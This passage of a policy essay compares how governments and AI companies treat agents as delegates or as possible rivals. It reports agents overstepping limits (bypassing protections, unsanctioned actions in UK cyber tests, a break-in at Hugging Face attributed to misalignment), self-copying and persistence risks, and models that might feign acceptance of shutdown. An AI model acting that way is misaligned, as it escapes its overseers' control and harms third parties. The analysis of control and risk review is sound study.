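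### What the name reveals about Washington's expectations

The name comes mostly from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial". Hendrix traces it to July 2025, when Trump complained that the technology wasn't artificial but "pure genius". He suggested "supreme intelligence" that December and later tried "superior" and "extreme". Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that he also asked his social media followers to choose between "super" and "superior", and "super" won 65 per cent of more than 50,000 votes. The use of a poll suggests that the government had not concluded that AI was about to supersede humanity.

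The order's stated reasons support the same reading. It justifies the name by citing the "limitless opportunities" the technology creates for Americans, and it describes today's best systems as tools that "amplify human ingenuity", which implies that they have no aims of their own.

Others have read more into the name. Guy Zidkia, who runs mylo AI, told Newsweek that adopting it "reflects recognition" of an evolution towards AI that surpasses human abilities. The order partly supports this reading, because its drafters clearly expect the technology to keep improving. But greater ability is only the first premise of the argument about rival AI, and the order does not mention unintended aims or whether people could reverse a mistake. Its definition also covers many programs that are no closer to surpassing human abilities than they were ten years ago.

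In Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), Jason Blazakis argues that the change "isn't just about nomenclature" and that Trump has "waded into a debate" over whether AI will lead to utopia or dystopia. The word does evoke that debate, and readers of Yudkowsky and Soares will see it as a warning in a way that casual readers won't. But the order takes no position on whether very capable AI would obey people, which is what the two camps disagree about.

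RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026) reports that on 14 September, fifteen days before he signed the order, Trump called himself "the Hoax Buster" and dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world. These posts make it very hard to read the new name, which Trump chose, as his prediction that AI will replace humanity. They don't strictly contradict the name, since someone could believe both that superintelligence is coming and that it will do as it is told.

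Hendrix explains the name by Trump's wish to appear dominant. He connects it with the official goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins". This explanation fits the evidence better than reading the name as a forecast of succession, because the rival in Trump's remark is China, and the winning country would own and control the prize. Lawler (2026), in *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding*, sees the name as an effort to shift the narrative about an unpopular technology. Both explanations concern motives, which we can't determine from the order, and both could be right.

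Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, argues that the way people talk about AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. If he is right, the new term could make the public more likely to see AI as an independent actor, even though the officials using it do not mean that.

### Does Washington take loss of control seriously?

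Trump's September posts are the best evidence that it doesn't. He called the danger a hoax and rejected calls for guardrails, writing that the only one required was a strong and smart president with a high IQ. Basu (2026) calls this a "war on AI doomers" in *I am the Hoax Buster*. A president's opinion counts for more than one office's because he can overrule the offices, but it isn't the only view within his administration.

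Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the cabinet was split over AI regulation. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, seemed open to it, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way. This account is second-hand, and it doesn't show that anyone in the cabinet fears AI as a rival to humanity. A treasury secretary could want rules because he worries about fraud or the stability of banks.

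Other signs are also ambiguous. An order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has "security" in its title, but its stated policy is innovation and defence against external threats. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Bessent and Vice President JD Vance as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Clayton's role might be to monitor AI systems or to monitor China. On 4 December Trump said of the technology that "sometimes it might be too super" and that people had to be "a little bit careful". His tone had changed slightly since September, but these remarks hardly amount to a policy.

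The clearest evidence of concern is the set of practices for control incidents that three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published in October. They want developers to limit how an agent could persist after its task or communicate without authorisation, and to pay particular attention to channels through which it could copy its own model. They also advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit security weaknesses. Most of these measures would be unnecessary if the only concern were an agent's handling of routine office purchases.

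These officials therefore treat loss of control as a practical problem, at least on a small scale. They don't claim that it could become permanent or that AI might displace humanity. They also can't make anyone follow their advice. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that when the administration presented the new name and the accord on 29 September, Vance spoke of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

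The government's capacity to act on the concern is also in doubt. NIST's centre for testing advanced AI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was responsible for NIST's part in the practices. In November the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), found that the centre's staff had been reporting informally to a White House office. ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), describes a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

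### Both meanings at NIST

NIST also runs the project on agent identity, which makes policy for agents as delegates. So NIST is both helping Maria's firm keep track of its purchasing agent and advising laboratories on what to do if an agent starts copying itself.

The October practices connect the two efforts by separating harm that an adversary directs from harm that an agent causes on its own initiative. If a fraudster's hidden instructions led the purchasing agent to overspend, NIST and its partners would treat that as an ordinary security problem, because an adversary directed the purchase. If the agent broke into the supplier's system on its own initiative, the break-in could count as a control incident. The firm might lose the same amount either way, but investigators can use the distinction to decide whether to look for an intruder or examine the agent.

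Journalists covering the practices have used the more dramatic term "rogue AI agents", as in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) and *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026). A reader could easily conclude that the agencies expect AI to rebel, though neither headline amounts to that claim. The agencies' term, "control incident", also covers much milder failures.

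NIST sometimes covers both subjects in one document. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) summarises a report on managing SI incidents that it published in November. The report deals with attacks on AI systems and with harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. It also identifies a need to clarify what developers, deployers and users are each responsible for, which is the same problem the supplier faces with its unpaid bill.

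The report also offers some evidence of what the new vocabulary means. It describes a workshop held on 14 May, four months before Trump renamed the technology, and attended by more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. When NIST wrote up their discussion in the autumn, it called the incidents "SI incidents". The participants couldn't have been making a statement about Super Intelligence, because the government hadn't yet adopted the term.

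### A regulator and a research institute in Britain

On 8 October the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, said it had questioned several organisations about recent tests of AI agents. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". California's AB 316 applies much the same principle to liability.

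The ICO's position clearly treats AI agents as delegates. It aims to prevent the misuse of personal data, and the organisation responsible for the data must answer for any misuse. The rule applies to a simple chatbot as much as to a very capable agent. It would be necessary even if AI always obeyed, because an obedient agent could unlawfully collect people's medical records on its principal's orders.

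But the tests that prompted the ICO's enquiries look like something from the literature on rival AI. Neely (2026), in *AI agents*, mentions reports of agents that bypassed protections, used unauthorised channels to communicate and reached outside systems. The ICO wanted to know what safeguards the people running the agents had in place, while a safety researcher looking at the same behaviour would want to know whether the agents were trying to escape supervision.

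The ICO put its questions to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and also to the UK's own AI Security Institute. In August the institute had reported 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI agents during its cyber tests (Abdullahi, 2026, *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*). The tests were permissive and involved real external systems, so the number doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. The institute was studying what dangerous AI might do, but for data protection purposes it was an organisation running software, and it had to explain to another part of the British state how it was supervising its agents.

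The institute's work, too, is only partly about rivals. It measures how well AI can carry out cyberattacks, and an agent that is good at hacking is dangerous when a criminal uses it, even if it always obeys him. Andy Burnham cited the institute's figures in November to support his warning about AI beyond human control, but that is one of several possible uses for them.

| | NIST's identity project | The October practices | The ICO's position | The AI Security Institute's cyber tests |
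|---|---|---|---|---|
| For whom does the system act? | The organisation that deploys it | The operator training, testing or using it | The organisation using it | The testers |
| What failure is the concern? | Nobody can tell who acted or with what permission | Serious uninstructed actions | Unlawful use of personal data | Powerful cyberattacks, by people or by AI |
| Who must answer for it? | The deployer, voluntarily | The operator, voluntarily | The organisation responsible for the data, by law | Nobody, since the tests are research |
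| Which systems are covered? | Organisations' own agents | Mainly highly capable agents working with little supervision | Any that handle personal data | Highly capable models |
| Still needed if AI always obeyed? | Yes | Much less | Yes | Yes, because criminals could use it |
| Which meaning? | Delegated agent | Both | Delegated agent | Both |

Neely, who advises companies on AI, had argued earlier on 8 October that existing law covers most of the harm agents cause. By evening, he wrote, a regulator had publicly said much the same. This is a fair reading of Nevinson's remark, but Neely noticed that the ICO's announcement was more cautious than his own argument. The ICO acknowledged that the way companies train AI models makes it technically difficult to comply with data protection law, and it was raising the limits of the law with the government. Neely accepted this as a correction. He also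 stressed that the ICO had made enquiries and received commitments, but hadn't found anyone in breach.

The ICO is still working out what the law requires of agents. It invited evidence until 20 November on six themes, including security, logging and who counts as the "controller" (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). In data protection law, the controller is whoever decides why and how to use personal data. The controller is usually obvious when a firm keeps a customer list, but less so when Maria tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier and it searches employees' emails for recommendations without being told to. The firm set the purpose, but the vendor designed the agent and the agent chose the method. The responses will help shape a statutory code on AI and automated decisions.

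This doesn't show that Britain has rejected the idea of a rival AI, or that Burnham's warning has replaced the regulators' approach. A data protection regulator has no power to ban superintelligence, and it would be odd for it to discuss humanity's successor in a statement about personal data. The same applies to the regulators' joint statement on personal agents, which the ICO helped to write. A prime minister's warning to a committee doesn't change any company's legal duties. The US president dismisses loss of control even though some of his agencies are preparing for it, while Britain's prime minister warns about it and British regulators mostly deal with other issues.

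### The EU, Singapore and China

The EU's AI Act of 2024 addresses both concerns. It requires that people oversee "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and be able to stop them. This protects the public against ordinary errors as well as disobedience. The act's preamble lists more specific risks from the most powerful general-purpose models, including problems of control and alignment with human intent, and models that copy themselves or train other models. The code of practice for those models develops the same concerns.

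The act's definition of AI also differs from the American one. The European Commission's first draft, in 2021, referred to "human-defined objectives", as American law still does. The final text replaced this phrase with "explicit or implicit objectives". The more likely reason is that many systems, such as spam filters, pick up their objectives from data without anybody writing them down, rather than that European lawmakers came to expect machines with aims of their own.

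Singapore's framework for agents is mainly about delegates, since it makes organisations responsible for limiting and supervising the agents they deploy. But the government also backed a scientific conference in April 2025 that led to the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which sets out research on assessing AI's risks, building trustworthy systems and keeping control of them after deployment. It is an agenda for scientists and creates no duties for companies, so it is evidence that Singapore thinks these risks are worth studying, but not that it expects them to occur.

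China's official texts contain a similar pair of ideas. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set targets under its "AI Plus" programme for agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The agents in that plan are products for businesses and households to use. A year earlier, a national standards committee had published an AI safety framework that lists the risk of AI acquiring resources, copying itself and trying to seize control from humans. A 2025 revision made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles.

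Neither Chinese document gives the government's whole view of AI, but one is more binding than the other. Local officials have to show progress towards the State Council's targets, while the safety framework is guidance. China is therefore probably more firmly committed to spreading agents than to guarding against the ones that might not obey.

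## Which meaning have AI companies adopted?

OpenAI uses both meanings. On 29 September 2026 it launched Dots, personal agents that run errands for their users, and the announcement presents AI as an assistant. A month later it published rules requiring its models to cooperate with people who try to correct them or shut them down, which might suggest that OpenAI also fears a rival.

Companies describe AI differently to different audiences. Product descriptions cover the tasks customers can hand over. Rules for model behaviour set out how a company wants its models to act, whoever is using them. Risk reports estimate how severe the harm from AI could be, and executives' forecasts describe a future in which today's products may hardly matter.

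### Dots and Muse

A dot is an assistant inside ChatGPT that keeps working between conversations. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and asks for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI presents dots as fuzzy, colourful characters that users can name. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request.

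The user in that example never asked the dot to watch the price. A good human assistant might do the same, and the dot still needs permission to ask for the money, so this initiative doesn't make it a rival AI. The user is clearly the principal. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users set a dot's goals and decide what it may do on its own. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* goes further, calling dots "an extension of you" in a heading. That sounds more like a tool, which is how American contract law treats an electronic agent, than like an office assistant, who has interests of her own.

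OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Wallet for some American subscribers on 13 November, giving Dots a way to pay. The dot receives a payment token instead of the card number. Steele (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that the user reviews the items and the total, picks a card, and approves the purchase with a check such as a fingerprint scan. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI promises this check for every purchase and says that cardholders keep their existing protections for eligible disputes.

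Suppose Maria's dot fills a basket with $900 of office supplies. She sees the total before anyone charges her card, and if she approves it, she can hardly claim later that the dot exceeded its authority. If the supplies never arrive, she can dispute the charge with her bank, as she could for any other purchase. That dispute involves only her, the bank and the shop, so this protection doesn't depend on OpenAI paying for a dot's mistakes.

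The approval step may not last. Steele reports that OpenAI eventually wants agents to have more control and expects users to delegate more over time. If Maria could tell her dot to buy whatever the office needs, the old questions about what she had authorised would return. Some retailers have banned AI agents from their sites, so those questions don't arise there.

Since 2 December, dots have also been able to log in to websites with a user's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the user approves the login and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the browser's cookies. OpenAI says the AI model never sees passwords that come from the password manager 1Password. That removes one danger of sharing a password, but the supplier's records may still show only that Maria logged in. OpenAI acknowledges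 that its defences against instructions hidden in web pages reduce the risk but don't eliminate it.

Meta's Muse is also a personal agent. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) treats the wider release of Dots as a move against it. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, 2026). Those people have signed up for an agent in the delegate sense, whatever Meta's executives think AI will eventually become.

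### Whose control does OpenAI's Model Spec protect?

AI developers in several countries now publish model specs, which describe how they want their models to behave. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues note in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (2026) that there is little independent guidance on writing them. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks the parties whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

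OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a safety rule takes priority and the model should refuse. If a user asks the model to make fun of them, that request generally takes priority over a weaker rule against abuse.

In October OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. Much of this concerns ordinary service to a customer. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the case of a user who might regret sending an angry email. Like a tactful secretary, the model may help the user think again, but it shouldn't treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

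A new section on oversight goes beyond customer service. Mowshowitz reports that a model must actively support attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down, and make its actions easy to inspect. The model should also flag any evidence that it is misaligned or that somebody has compromised its oversight.

The duty to accept oversight is more than obedience to the customer. If a fraudster told his agent to hide its activity from OpenAI, an agent that followed the Spec would refuse, even though a perfectly obedient one would comply. The duty therefore protects people other than the customer, in this case from a human criminal. It would apply equally to a model that tried to hide its activity when no one had told it to.

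Mowshowitz quotes a sentence that covers both meanings. OpenAI doesn't want a model to form its own private view of a person's true wishes, or to settle "what future society should choose". The first half describes a presumptuous assistant, and the second an AI system that has begun to make decisions for humanity, possibly with the best intentions.

The Spec's new list of risks makes the two meanings of "agent" harder to separate. The old list had misaligned goals, execution errors and harmful instructions. The new one has manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. Misreading $500 as $900 and secretly diverting money to buy itself computing power would both count as failures that originate with the model. Mowshowitz would keep misaligned goals separate from execution errors, and he is right to do so when the aim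 is to work out which kind of AI a policy is about. But investigators often can't tell at first which of the two caused a failure. OpenAI, for example, took time to attribute the July break-in at Hugging Face to misalignment.

That break-in happened during an evaluation. Another of the new rules requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless told otherwise, even when a task looks like a test or a simulation. Under this rule, a break-in wouldn't be excused because it seemed to be part of an exercise. But OpenAI has relaxed its general rule on side effects, which used to bind everyone and which a user can now override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although the answer from an AI model he consulted was that it would make no practical difference.

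"Human control" in the Spec mostly means control by OpenAI, then by developers, then by users. In its March explanation, OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one for models to pursue autonomously. It wants models to follow the chain of command even when some people disagree with the result. This makes sense as a precaution against a rival, because a model that judged for itself what was good for humanity might overrule the people it served. But it leaves a company at the top of the chain and includes the public only as users.

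In the same explanation, OpenAI promises some restraint in using that position. It commits never to use its background instructions in ChatGPT to undermine the model's objectivity, and says it intends to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue. That intention is close to the duty of loyalty that Riedl and Desai want for shopping agents, although a customer would probably find it harder to enforce than a legal duty.

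### Microsoft's code and Nadella's insiders

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that the code sets boundaries for the models Microsoft builds itself. According to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, the 37-page draft is meant to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and to guide models from 2027.

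The draft ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task if they could finish it only by working around the rules. Under that rule, a purchasing agent that found nothing suitable for $500 would have to report that it had failed rather than break into the supplier's system to lower the prices.

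The purchasing agent example shows that the code would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, since customers also want software that stays within its limits. Microsoft nevertheless justifies the code by the prospect of superintelligence. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, argues for building superintelligence that remains in the service of people and of humanity in general. He contrasts this with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

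It is less clear whose servant the AI would be. Humanity can't instruct an agent or withdraw its authority, so in practice somebody has to act on humanity's behalf. For Microsoft's own models, that would be Microsoft, its customers or a government. Suleyman's ideal rules out a rival but leaves open who would decide when people disagreed.

The code is also narrower than its name suggests, because it covers only Microsoft's own models. OpenAI is bringing specialist dots for organisations to Microsoft Agent 365, which companies use to manage their AI agents. A dot that a firm managed there would still follow OpenAI's rules.

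Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, made the related argument in October that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised. He said an authorised person should always be able to stop the model in the middle of a task. The Next Web covered his remarks in *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (2026).

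An insider works for the organisation, so the comparison starts from the idea of a delegate. The two failures Nadella names also fit a delegate. An insider who makes a mistake is still trying to do the job, and a compromised insider is under someone else's influence, usually a human's. He doesn't mention an insider who turns against the company for reasons of their own, which is the case closest to a rival AI. The advice would help there too, because a company can stop a disloyal system mid-task without first finding out why it is misbehaving.

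Nadella's comparison works best for models that are roughly as capable as people. Unlike an AI system, a human insider can't make copies of themselves, and is rarely much cleverer than all their colleagues combined. The comparison also suits Microsoft's business, because the company sells an identity service for AI agents.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Microsoft's draft code | Nadella's comparison |
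|---|---|---|---|
| For whom does the system act? | Users and developers, within OpenAI's limits | Users of Microsoft's own models | The company that uses it |
| What failure is the concern? | Misread wishes, harmful requests, resistance to oversight | A model that puts its task or autonomy above human control | A model that errs or that someone has compromised |
| Who must answer for it? | OpenAI, by its own promise | Microsoft, by its own promise | The company that uses it |
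| Which systems are covered? | OpenAI's models | Microsoft's own models | Advanced models |
| Still needed if AI always did what its principal wanted? | Yes, because some users want harmful things | Much less | Much less |
| Which meaning? | Both | Both | Mainly delegated agent |

### Anthropic's risk report and METR's review

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. This is the clearest case of a company using the second meaning, because a firm that thought of AI only as a delegate would have no reason to estimate that risk. The estimate is reassuring, though, since Anthropic investigated whether its models were dangerous rivals and concluded that they weren't yet.

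METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of that claim on 20 October. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right. But it attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training models to have good aims. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

METR's explanation makes the claim less reassuring about the future. A model that is safe because it can't do much harm becomes less safe as it improves, whereas improvement would be much less worrying if the model were safe because it had good aims. Anthropic's claim was also about the models of July, and the argument that a model can't do much harm has to be made again for each stronger one.

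METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Suppose someone starts out thinking that there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and suppose the tests never raise a false alarm. If they would catch nine out of ten dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance to about 1 per cent. If they would catch only half, the chance falls much less:

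0.10 × 0.5 ÷ (0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90) ≈ 0.05

These invented figures show how Anthropic and METR could agree that the risk was low but disagree about how much the report had added to anyone's confidence. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic also sells Claude as a product that does people's work. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes the "kind of entity we would like Claude to be". Mowshowitz contrasts this emphasis on character with the Model Spec's emphasis on rules for action. The word "entity" describes what Anthropic hopes to build, though it may sound more like a rival than "extension of you" does. A company can hope that an entity will be a good employee. The risk report is much better evidence of what Anthropic worries about.

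### Executives' forecasts and the White House accord

Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta in 2025 to lead its superintelligence laboratory, has written an essay warning against a "handover" of society to AI. Meta was also signing up millions of people for Muse. A person can reasonably let an agent book a restaurant without wanting AI to run the country, so the essay is compatible with promoting Muse if Muse leaves its users in charge.

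They are harder to reconcile if people hand over control gradually, as Kulveit and his co-authors fear, because the risk then comes partly from the success of products like Muse. Somebody else would sell the agents if Meta didn't, as the company could reply, but this kind of competitive pressure would also make a gradual handover hard to stop.

Wang could think a handover unlikely and still consider it bad enough to write about, so the warning is not necessarily a forecast. Suleyman's "humanist superintelligence" is a goal, and people set goals for things that might not happen otherwise. OpenAI does make a forecast when it says it expects users to delegate more of their shopping. That forecast is about agents as delegates, and OpenAI can make it more likely to come true by changing a setting.

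Companies also signed an accord at the White House on 29 September, the day Trump ordered agencies to rename AI. The accord had to be acceptable to every company that signed it and to a president who had dismissed the idea of an AI takeover as a hoax two weeks earlier. By signing, a company showed what it was willing to promise in that setting. Its own researchers might want it to promise more, and it might have promised less on its own.

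### Is it all marketing?

Some people think companies talk about dangerous superintelligence to sell their products. A firm that warns that its technology could overpower humanity also tells investors that it has built something extraordinary. It may also hope for safety rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* reports that Suleyman described AI designed "to serve humans, not replace them" when he announced seven new Microsoft models for tasks including transcription and coding. Few people fear that a transcription program will replace humanity, so the promise was easy to make about those products.

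The motive is real, but the warnings may still be true, just as burglars exist even though locksmiths profit from fear of them. Warnings can also hurt the company that makes them, since they encourage regulators and give people who later sue evidence that the company knew about a danger. When OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in to misalignment, it admitted that a fault in its own model had led its agents to harm another company. That may have made the agents look capable, but few customers want an assistant that breaks into other people's computers. METR, which doesn't sell a chatbot, also took Anthropic's risk seriously enough to review it.

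The opposite charge is that companies talk about assistants to hide the risk. Keverenge reports that dots run on GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model. A fuzzy character with a name makes it easy to forget that this model has its own computer, works while its user sleeps and might read instructions a criminal has hidden on a web page. Describing the same software as "an extension of you" also suggests that the user is responsible for whatever it does.

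Companies can answer that the description is accurate. Most people who use a dot want help with a task such as getting a refund on a television, and a discussion of AI as humanity's successor wouldn't help them. OpenAI also publishes its rules and its account of the July incident. This is a good answer to the complaint that product pages leave out superintelligence. It is less convincing for risks to the user, such as hidden instructions, because people need to know about those when deciding whether to approve a login.

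Either charge could be true without anyone lying. OpenAI says that dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec and that staff from many departments approve the final version. These people may support the same policy for different reasons. One contributor may have pushed for the section on shutdown because she fears AI could become a rival to humanity, and another may have accepted it because corporate customers want to be able to turn the system off.

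Published commitments also describe how companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. OpenAI stresses that the Spec is a target and gives several reasons why a model may miss it. For example, training can lag behind the text, or a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Anthropic similarly warns that Claude might not always live up to its constitution. A model that promised to accept shutdown would appear to follow the rule even if it did not mean to keep the promise.

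The Spec's timing offers one clue about what OpenAI believes. OpenAI said in March that it usually writes the Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months. If that still held in October, OpenAI added the duty to support correction and shutdown because it considered the duty relevant to models it had or would soon have. That is stronger evidence of practical concern than an essay about the distant future would be, although OpenAI could have added the duty even if it thought a catastrophe unlikely.

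Commitments that expose a company to risk are better evidence still. In November OpenAI announced that it would let METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. The assessors can publish their own findings, though OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask for delays. Inviting experts to look for misalignment would be an odd risk for a company that regarded it purely as a selling point. Microsoft will face a similar test in 2027, when it has to decide whether to sell a model that follows its code less reliably than a competitor's model completes its tasks.
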